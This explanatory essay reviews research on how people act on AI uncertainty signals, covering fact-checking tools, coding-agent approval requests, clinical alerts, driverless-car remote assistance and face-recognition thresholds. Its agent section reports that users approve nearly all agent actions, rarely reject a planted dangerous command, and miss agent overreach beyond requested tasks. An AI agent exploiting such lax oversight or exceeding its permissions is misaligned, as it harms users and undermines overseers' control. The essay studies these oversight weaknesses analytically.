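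Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant who saw it said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information. Similarly, an interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study took a high confidence score as proof that the system had already checked. However, the group that saw the diagram was also the least confident in its own answers, so the diagram didn't simply reassure people.

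The explanation remains a conjecture. The diagram changed the level of detail, but it also laid out the answer as arguments for and against a claim. That layout alone might have reduced checking, and no group saw it without the percentages.

Marking individual words instead increased agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues think the marks gave people "local reassurance". One possible explanation is that a fluent answer contains many high-probability words, so much of the text has little or no red behind it and appears to have been checked. But a token's probability partly reflects the choice of wording, so a reader who treats a word with little or no red as a confirmed fact has fallen into object drift.

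Participants' agreement with the AI rose by similar amounts whether its answers were right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) or wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so the gains and losses cancelled out. Some participants found that the marks helped them decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

Checking also improved accuracy less than one might expect. The group shown the diagram checked far less than the group shown no uncertainty, but scored only about one percentage point lower, which was not a significant difference. The questions were hard enough that many people could look for evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. People probably checked more than they would in everyday use, because the search tools were on the screen and the subject was medicine.

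### Hedges and sources

A plain hedge may be more likely than a diagram to send people to a source, because a diagram gives them something to study in place of the evidence. Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, argue that cues such as "I'm not sure..." motivate people to verify. They examined verification in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and report positive effects on user experience.

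People who checked answers by relying on the agent's own explanations reported lower trust and reliance than those who consulted information sources, but found the process smoother. An explanation can repeat the original mistake, so reading it isn't an independent check. The lower trust could mean that people noticed weak reasoning, or only that they had found no outside confirmation. Reported trust doesn't show which method caught more errors. Asisof and colleagues also stress that people need some basic expertise to check efficiently.

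Sohn, Hong and Park measured the effect of a hedge on checking more directly in a 2025 pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. They gave six people quiz questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers included "I'm not sure", and each came with a source that either supported it or was clearly unrelated. Participants could click a button to view the source but could not search elsewhere. They opened it for 70% of answers with a hedge and 30% of those without.

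When people opened the source, they used what they found, accepting about 58% of answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. But the hedge had little effect on acceptance overall. Participants saw 60 answers in each condition, and the hedge reduced the number they accepted by four when the source was relevant and by six when it was not.

These results are only suggestive, partly because there were just six participants. The published figures also imply that people accepted almost every answer with an unrelated source they hadn't opened, but only about 60% of answers with a relevant source they hadn't opened, even though they had little way of knowing which kind it was. The test also made checking unusually easy, and a hedge that prompts someone to click a button might not prompt them to spend ten minutes searching.

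### Choosing what to check in a long answer

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and few users have time to check them all. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that helps people choose which ones to check. To design it, the researchers asked 12 people who used language models every day to read AI-written texts and mark anything doubtful. The readers questioned single dates, whole passages and how two facts fitted together. They usually wanted to search for names and dates but to ask the model about vague wording. If a doubt seemed minor or hard to settle, some kept it in mind and read on, so a count of searches would miss that distrust.

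U-Lens works in four steps:

1. It identifies words, sentences and passages that could be wrong, and statements that seem to conflict.
2. For each word, sentence or passage, it estimates the probability that evidence supports it. The estimate comes from signals recorded while the model was writing, such as token probabilities. Mei and colleagues fitted the estimator to examples that another AI model had labelled with the help of web searches.
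3. It subtracts this probability from 1 to get a priority score, so a claim with a 30% chance of support scores 0.7. It then lists the items from highest to lowest.
4. When the user selects an item, it shows what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source or asking the model a particular question.

For conflicting statements, the score is instead an AI model's confidence that it has found a conflict, so two items with the same score can be doubtful in different ways.

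Mei and colleagues tested U-Lens with 18 people aged 18 to 26, who had to check AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate. Each person checked one text with U-Lens and another with a simpler display, which used the same estimator to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to make exactly five checks on each text.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
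| Checks spent on items without an error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgements on checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The difference in correct judgements was not significant, but the other three differences were. People wasted fewer checks with U-Lens. Because everyone had to make five checks, the study can't show whether U-Lens makes people check more.

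Participants were still better at finding items that contained errors than at recognising that those items were wrong. About 97% of the items they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so a participant who called every item wrong would have scored much higher than 72.5%. Some participants may have decided that they couldn't verify an item, which would lower the score even if they hadn't believed the error.

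Mei and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-8B, and left out texts that were nearly free of errors. If a stronger model made fewer mistakes, more of the highlighted items would be harmless, and the tool would probably lead users to make more unnecessary checks.

Six participants worried that the highlights fragmented their reading or drew attention away from the rest of the text. One said that if an unmarked sentence contained a factual error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". This is a serious problem if the estimator misses an important mistake, because a user without the tool might have read that sentence more carefully.

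### When an agent stops to ask

AI agents that take actions can respond to doubt by stopping to ask a clarification question, such as which of two databases the user meant, or to request approval before running a command. But approval requests usually come from a rule about the type of action, whether or not the model is unsure. Users can learn little from them about the chance of a mistake, because they can appear even before a safe, correctly chosen command.

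The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic also used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping:

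| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Many of these stops happen for reasons other than doubt about whether the agent's work is right. For example, an agent may need a password but have no doubt about how to use it.

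Claude stops to ask questions more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, though it concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. This is weak evidence of calibration, because complex tasks involve more choices, and an agent that asked about a fixed share of its choices would also ask more often. A better test would compare how often the agent made mistakes after asking and after going ahead without asking.

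### Does approval become routine?

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval. New users did so for the whole session about 20% of the time, and users with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

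That may be true of some users, but both rates of interruption are low. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Each turn can also involve many actions. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user message led to about ten on average.

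Users who do see requests to approve individual actions almost always grant them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%. This doesn't prove that people are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented, though plans may need changes more often than commands do.

An experiment in the same post provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with the agent on coding tasks. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

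Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command wouldn't have damaged their own work. The decline over a session is consistent with people paying less attention, though testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from those who saw fewer. Even allowing for these objections, 13.6% is so low that approval requests are probably not an effective safeguard.

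Developers' own accounts also suggest that approval is often cursory. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't make up for this, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, and its sample wasn't representative, but knowing about the risk in general was evidently not enough to make people careful.

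Letting people set rules in advance may not solve the problem. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had requested. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), rules that people wrote themselves blocked fewer of these actions than either approving each action or having a model review it. People explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the system asked them.

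### What usage logs cannot show

When someone clicks "approve", the log doesn't show whether they understood the command, trusted the agent or just wanted to get on with the work. Answers to clarification questions are equally hard to interpret. If an agent offers two approaches and the user picks one, the log doesn't show whether the user understood how the two differed.

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a suspected mistake. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Once someone turns on automatic approval, there are no decisions about individual actions to record, so it is unclear from the data whether they are watching closely or have left the room.

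Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe what happens after a session or ask users whether they got what they wanted. It uses a model to judge success from signs in the transcript, such as passing tests. These signs can show whether the code worked, but not whether the user understood why the agent asked a question.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Participants mostly understood AI agents through what they could see, such as code changes and logs, and were less sure what decisions the agents made or how they used data out of view. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Some proposed systems learn from a user's past decisions when to stop asking for approval, so they could treat a tired user's clicks as permission for similar actions in future.

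Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an agent's request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval requests show the command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, yet approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Longer explanations don't necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found that people missed small but consequential errors when a display listed an agent's actions at length.

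The experiment with the dangerous command has a similar limitation. Most testers approved the command, but the experiment doesn't show whether they failed to read it or read it without recognising the danger. Fewer requests might help people who have stopped reading them. People who can't tell what a command will do need a short description of its effects, including whether they can undo it.

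## How do professionals act on an AI's doubt?

Most people in the experiments described so far knew little about the questions they were answering. A doctor or pharmacist who doubts an AI's answer can often work out a better one, so an AI's doubt should be more useful to them. Their training might also protect them from misreading it. The most direct test, an experiment with hospital clinicians, suggests that medical training gives little protection when an AI withholds a prediction. Records from hospitals and driverless car companies cover far more decisions, but they usually show what staff did without explaining their reasons.

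### "The model defers to you"

One proposal for making medical AI safer is to withhold predictions that are probably wrong and leave those decisions to the clinician. Researchers call this selective prediction and have mostly tested it by simulation. Wherever the AI would abstain, they substitute the decision a clinician made without AI. This assumes that clinicians who know the AI has abstained will decide exactly as they would without it.

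*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these or none, so for each case the clinicians had to decide separately on antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

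Each clinician treated nine patients in written cases drawn from real hospital records. The first three cases had no AI. In the other six, an AI scored each condition from 0 (unlikely) to 100 (likely), and three of these cases included at least one prediction the researchers had classed as potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones.

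The table covers only the conditions on which the AI was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Undertreatment (share of needed treatments not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Overtreatment (share of unneeded treatments given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated almost all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. A simulation would have assumed 62% accuracy and 31% undertreatment, but clinicians who saw the message missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than that. The increase in undertreatment was statistically significant, while the remaining loss of accuracy was not. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

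The experiment gave selective prediction an unusual advantage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. Only about one in nine of the withheld predictions was correct. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would probably withhold more correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

Everyone saw the cases without AI first, and no control group continued without it, so tiredness or the order of the cases could explain part of the increase in undertreatment. A general drift towards treating less should also have reduced overtreatment among clinicians who saw the message, and it didn't, but a control group would have given a clearer answer.

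### Why silence might mean "no disease"

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message about a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Undertreatment was about as common when clinicians saw this message (42%) as when the AI wrongly marked the condition as unlikely (41%), which supports their interpretation.

The misreading would be understandable, because clinicians often read reports that mention only what someone found, and a condition missing from such a report is usually one that nobody saw. Before they could continue, clinicians in this group had to select, from three options, the statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". This shows that they could recognise the correct meaning, but not that they kept it in mind while treating patients.

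Another possible explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, a clinician may settle on heart failure and stop considering other diagnoses.

Both explanations imply that clinicians would treat a withheld condition less often even when the patient didn't have it. Overtreatment should then have been lower with the message than without AI, but it was 41% with the message and 40% without AI. The estimates are very imprecise, with a confidence interval of 19% to 68% for the group that saw the message, so the experiment could easily have missed a fall. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when they saw the message, which is further evidence that they didn't treat it as neutral.

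Jabbour and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier wildlife conservation study by Bondi and colleagues, in which withholding the AI's answer reduced the harm from bad advice. The AI in that study either gave its whole answer or withheld it, but in the clinical experiment the AI's other two predictions stayed on the screen. Clinicians may read more into one missing prediction when they can see the other two than they would if the AI gave no answer at all.

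### Medical training and experience with AI

Longer medical training seemed to help clinicians resist wrong predictions. These predictions lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points among the 191 physicians and by 18 among the 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. But the message increased undertreatment about equally in both groups, by 11 points for physicians and 10 for the others.

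Experience with similar tools may matter more. Undertreatment rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision support tool and by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these subgroup differences for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often male, and more of them were physicians. Physicians as a whole were not protected in this way, so profession alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but age or the kind of hospital might.

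### How much uncertainty to show

Instead of withholding a prediction, a system can show it with information about how uncertain it is. Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations from an AI with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a large amount. They proposed three ways in which this information could affect appropriate reliance:

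- mental model calibration, or how well a person's idea of the AI matches what it can do
- cognitive load, or the mental effort that the task demands
- perceived transparency, or how open the system seems about its workings

Both amounts improved mental model calibration and cognitive load, which were linked to more appropriate reliance. The large amount did not increase perceived transparency, but perceived transparency was not linked to more appropriate reliance. Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount works best.

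That conclusion goes somewhat further than these results. The large amount of information fell short only on transparency, the one factor that did not seem to affect reliance. The researchers varied the amount of information but did not directly vary the three mechanisms, so something else could explain the link between a better understanding of the AI and better reliance. The stronger finding is that some information about uncertainty was better than none.

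Showing pharmacists an AI's uncertainty may increase their mental effort. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 30 pharmacists each verify 200 medications, half of them with an AI's help, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Those who saw the AI's uncertainty looked at the original images for longer. Tsai and colleagues interpret this as extra mental processing and warn that it could become a burden. But pharmacists are supposed to check those images, so some of the extra time may have been useful verification. Its value depends on how many more errors pharmacists catch.

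### What written cases leave out

Jabbour and colleagues' participants finished the survey in about 20 minutes and received a $50 gift card. Clinicians on a ward can order another test, ask a colleague, or return to the patient an hour later and change the treatment. The 42% is the undertreatment rate for a single survey decision, on conditions the AI usually got wrong, not the share of hospital patients who would go untreated.

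The direction of the difference is hard to predict. Second looks would catch some missed diagnoses, while time pressure could cause more. The risk of a malpractice claim might make a clinician more cautious, but in this study caution could mean either giving a treatment or withholding it.

A short survey also can't show how clinicians' interpretation of a signal changes with use. After seeing the same message for a hundred patients and learning what was wrong with each, a clinician might interpret it correctly or stop noticing it. Hospital alerts offer some evidence because staff have worked with them for years.

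### Alerts that are usually false

Many hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The warning indicates a risk to the patient, but not how unsure the software is. Staff learn from experience how often the warnings are right, and they use that to judge how far to trust the next one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model made by Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software. The updated model, which 731 hospitals used as of August 2025, gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the score threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

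| Health system | Threshold score | AUROC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Scores above the threshold followed by sepsis within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 2% |

The model discriminates well, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged never developed sepsis, because sepsis is rare. Of every 1,000 visits in the Michigan data, about 41 involved sepsis and 959 did not. The model flagged 25 of the 41 and 163 (17%) of the 959, so only 25 of the 188 flagged patients (13%) had sepsis.

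The same score also means different things in different places. A score of 30 is more than twice the threshold in Michigan but below the threshold at MetroHealth. A nurse who moved between the two would have to relearn what the scores mean.

A separate evaluation of the same model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, reports that 14.5% of alerts were true when counted by hospital stay and about 4% when counted by individual prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Counting by prediction can exaggerate the burden of false alerts because hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, as Wong and colleagues recommend. An alert counted as false after four hours may also prove right the next day.

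### What an override means

Clinicians dismiss most of the drug alerts they see. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. Many of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than AI, but the override rates show how professionals respond to frequent computer warnings.

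The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because there are too many. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so clinicians dismiss true alerts along with false ones. But a high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, because clinicians are right to dismiss useless alerts. The review describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were later found to be clinically insignificant. Staff who overrode nine out of ten of those alerts could have been making good decisions. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

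The best evidence against habit as the main cause of overrides comes from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. Clinicians overrode important alerts less often than unimportant ones, whereas habit would produce similar rates for both. The alerts appeared when a clinician prescribed a common type of painkiller to a patient whose genes make them process it slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% when the patient had an earlier prescription or record of such a painkiller, and about 4% otherwise. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the more serious genetic result (30%) than for those with the milder one (39%).

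The clinicians were evidently using information about the patient, although having taken a drug before doesn't guarantee that it is safe to continue. The override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so there was no clear sign of growing fatigue.

Overriding an alert can also mean deciding to check before acting. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of the 1,243 alerts and had to choose a reason from a list. In 471 of these overrides (63%), they said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement or review the patient's chart. The recorded reasons don't show whether they did, and clinicians may have chosen a respectable reason because it was the quickest way to close the window. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance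 Capacity* therefore advises managers to look at staff's reasons, their response times and what later happened to patients, as well as the override rate.

### Workload and feedback

The number of alerts probably matters. The drug safety review cites a finding by Ancker and colleagues that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's record produced more of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. These were self-reports from a single point in time, and wards with more alerts may also have sicker patients and less time for each one, which could itself reduce vigilance.

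Some of this change is a reasonable response to the work alerts create. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 scores above the threshold to find one patient who develops sepsis within four hours. If each evaluation took five minutes, finding that patient would take between two and nearly six hours. Staff with other patients waiting can't treat every alert as an emergency, so they come to read an alert as a request to look when they have time, although the designers meant it as a request to look immediately.

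Feedback should correct clinicians who have learned the wrong meaning for an alert, but it is often poor. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert and sees the patient recover learns that dismissing it was safe, but one who gives antibiotics can't tell whether the patient recovered because the treatment worked or because the alert was false. This makes ignored false alarms easier to recognise than successful warnings. Hospitals could help by telling staff what share of the alerts on their own ward had been right.

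Fewer false alarms may not be enough either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* reviews research on sepsis systems and concludes that their benefit may depend heavily on how soon a clinician confirms the alert and acts on it. It also finds that studies handle basic matters inconsistently, such as whether the alert goes to a nurse, a physician or an emergency team.

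### Weather forecasters and AI ensembles

Weather forecasters have long used ensembles to gauge uncertainty. They run a model many times with small variations, such as slightly different starting conditions, and treat a wider spread of results as a sign of greater uncertainty. AI weather models are much faster than traditional physics-based models, so forecasters could run thousands of versions instead of a few dozen.

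More runs help only if their spread reflects the real uncertainty. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) describes an AI model that predicted weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. The model forecast each gauge skilfully, but its predictions of how the gauges varied together were worse than random selections from past records. The manager of one port could use its forecasts, but they could badly mislead an emergency agency that wanted to know the chance of several ports flooding in the same week. That would be a role mismatch, because the signal supports the manager's use but not the agency's.

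Working forecasters seem alert to this kind of problem. In interviews for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026), one participant described a workshop where operational forecasters told a researcher who worked on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, that they couldn't use it. Other interviewees were initially enthusiastic about AI ensembles but found that the models failed unpredictably. A central worry was physical consistency, meaning that temperature, wind and other quantities fit together as the laws of physics require. Air quality and flood models, which take weather forecasts as input, often assume this consistency.

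These forecasters had an advantage over the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, who were seeing an unfamiliar message. The forecasters knew how an ensemble should behave and what other people would use it for. However, the evidence comes from second-hand accounts of what forecasters said, not measurements of their decisions. Some of their reluctance may be attachment to familiar tools, which would lead them to rely too little on the AI where its forecasts are good.

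### When driverless cars ask for help

Remote staff who assist driverless cars receive requests for help throughout their shifts. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. When a car sends a question, an available agent answers it and then moves on to a request from another car.

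When a driverless car requests help from remote staff, that is weak evidence that the car is seriously unsure. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. In its reply, published alongside that of the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), Waymo said that its cars request help in ambiguous situations even when they can confidently proceed. The cars resolve the vast majority of these questions themselves before a remote agent answers. An agent could reasonably learn that most requests don't matter much but that occasionally one does.

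In a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

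The car had correctly stopped and sent a human agent a clear question about the right object, but the agent gave the wrong answer. The NTSB hasn't determined why, so it would be premature to blame workload or habit.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that this incident casts doubt on companies' claims that their cars can reject bad advice. How well a car can do so probably depends on the kind of advice. It can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question that its own software couldn't resolve.

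The incident was one of many involving school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete. The figures don't distinguish violations where an agent had answered a question from those where the car acted alone.

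Agents who move straight to the next car may not see the result of their answer, so they depend on their employer for feedback. Tesla says that it audits random help requests and takes operators off duty for coaching if they lack the necessary knowledge. Aurora, whose remote staff work 12-hour shifts, records sessions and investigates errors. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they don't show how often staff answer correctly. According to the report from Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose even how often their vehicles receive help.

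Requests can also arrive all at once. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Staffing for the average number of requests fails when a single cause makes many cars request confirmation at the same moment.

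Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could act "more decisively". If that information resolves the cars' doubt, they will send fewer unnecessary requests. If the update mainly makes them proceed despite doubt that would previously have led to a request, the backlog will shrink, but the cars will no longer report some of their doubt to a person. The remaining requests would then indicate more serious doubt than before, and agents used to the old system would have to learn to take them more seriously.

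## What do organisations do with an AI's score?

Clinicians and remote agents see an AI's signal while they are handling a case. Other people make decisions without seeing the system's output because their organisation has already simplified it. The organisation turns a score into a category such as "match", acts on the category, and reports the result. The evidence on these steps consists mainly of documented cases, several of which became public through lawsuits, and one very large trial in breast screening.

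### How a score becomes a conclusion

A threshold is the score above or below which an organisation acts. Suppose face search software rates the similarity of two photographs from 0 to 1, and a police force sets its threshold at 0.6. Photographs that score 0.61 and 0.95 both become "potential matches", while one that scores 0.59 is left out of the results. The force then follows a procedure for potential matches, such as sending the name to a detective. If the detective writes that facial recognition identified the suspect, a reader can't tell what the score was, how many other candidates the search returned or how often such candidates are wrong.

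In their 1958 book on organisations, James March and Herbert Simon called this last step uncertainty absorption. It occurs when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. The recipient can do little to check the inference and mostly has to decide how far to trust the sender. This gives a lot of influence to whoever is closest to the evidence.

Organisations have to pass on conclusions without all the evidence behind them, since a police chief has no time to compare every pair of photographs. March and Simon called this "uncertainty absorption". It does harm when the conclusion sounds stronger than the evidence and the people who receive it can't recover what was left out. March and Simon were writing about people, and a colleague can ask a person how sure they were. With an AI score, much of the absorption happens through a setting that someone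 chose months earlier for every future case.

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), who studied missile guidance systems, argued that doubt about a technology is lowest at a middle distance from it, among people who are committed to the technology and use its results without having produced them. In his account, the people who produce the knowledge are often fairly unsure because they know its weak points. Outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology are also unsure.

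On this account, a police force that buys face search software would doubt it less than the software's makers do. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found this pattern too simple. The producers and users of climate models were hard to separate, and modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models.

### What a "99% match" means

A face search compares one photograph with every photograph in a database. Each comparison has a tiny chance of a false match, in which photographs of two different people score above the threshold, so the larger the database, the more likely a search is to produce at least one false match.

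A search of a database of one million people, with one photograph each, returns about one wrong candidate on average if the threshold allows one false match per million comparisons, and about ten if it allows one per 100,000. Suppose police run 200 searches, and the person they are looking for is in the database in 100 of them. The software finds that person in 95 of those 100.

| False match rate | People in database | Right candidates in 200 searches | Wrong candidates | Share of candidates who are right |
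|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million | 1 million | 95 | 200 | 32% |
| 1 per 100,000 | 1 million | 95 | 2,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 per million | 19 million | 95 | 3,800 | 2.4% |

The looser threshold would probably find some of the five people the strict one missed, but even finding all five would raise the share of correct candidates to only 4.8%. As the last row shows, database size matters too, so a false match rate that suits a city's records could be far too high for a national system.

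A "99% match" describes how similar two photographs look to the software, not the probability that they show the same person, which is what the detective needs. Confusing the two is object drift. People can misread the false match rate in the same way. A rate of one in a million is the chance that a given stranger will match, not the chance that a given match is a stranger.

A candidate with a 32% chance of being right is still a very useful lead. Suppose a detective checks whether each candidate was in the area on the day of the crime, and all the right candidates were, but only one in 20 of the wrong ones. The check leaves 95 right candidates and 10 of the 200 wrong ones, so about 90% of those left are right. The check helps this much because it doesn't depend on appearance. Showing the candidate's photograph to a witness would add much less, since the software picked the candidate for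 looking like the suspect.

### British police and the choice of threshold

British police use software to search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. In the winter of 2023, the Home Office (the UK's interior ministry) and its partners commissioned a test of this software to help police understand and reduce bias. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, carried out the test.

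The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database still returned a candidate, producing a false lead. At the same low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people (about one in 2,500), 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (about one in 18).

Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, according to the news site DESIblitz, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The change reduced the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained that they were getting fewer potential suspects. The council reversed its decision the following month.

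That fall doesn't show how many offenders the police would have missed. In the worked example, loosening the threshold adds 1,800 wrong candidates and at most five right ones, so a force that judged the system by its number of leads would prefer the looser setting even if almost all the extra leads were wrong. The forces may still have had a reasonable case, since a stricter threshold loses some true matches and specially trained operators run the searches. But to weigh the gains against the harm, they needed to know how many of the extra candidates were right, and their reported complaint was about the number of leads.

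The certainty trough doesn't explain this decision well. Police leaders knew about the laboratory's finding when they returned to the lower threshold, so they seem to have accepted the doubt to get more leads. Uncertainty absorption better describes what happened further from the decision. According to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the UK's data protection regulator was in regular contact with the government and police bodies but heard about the bias only in late November 2025, so it couldn't have questioned the threshold on that basis any earlier.

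The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that the technology had gone into use "without adequate safeguards". DIGIT reports that the APCC also said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, which it attributed more to luck than design. This is only modestly reassuring unless someone has traced what happened after the false matches.

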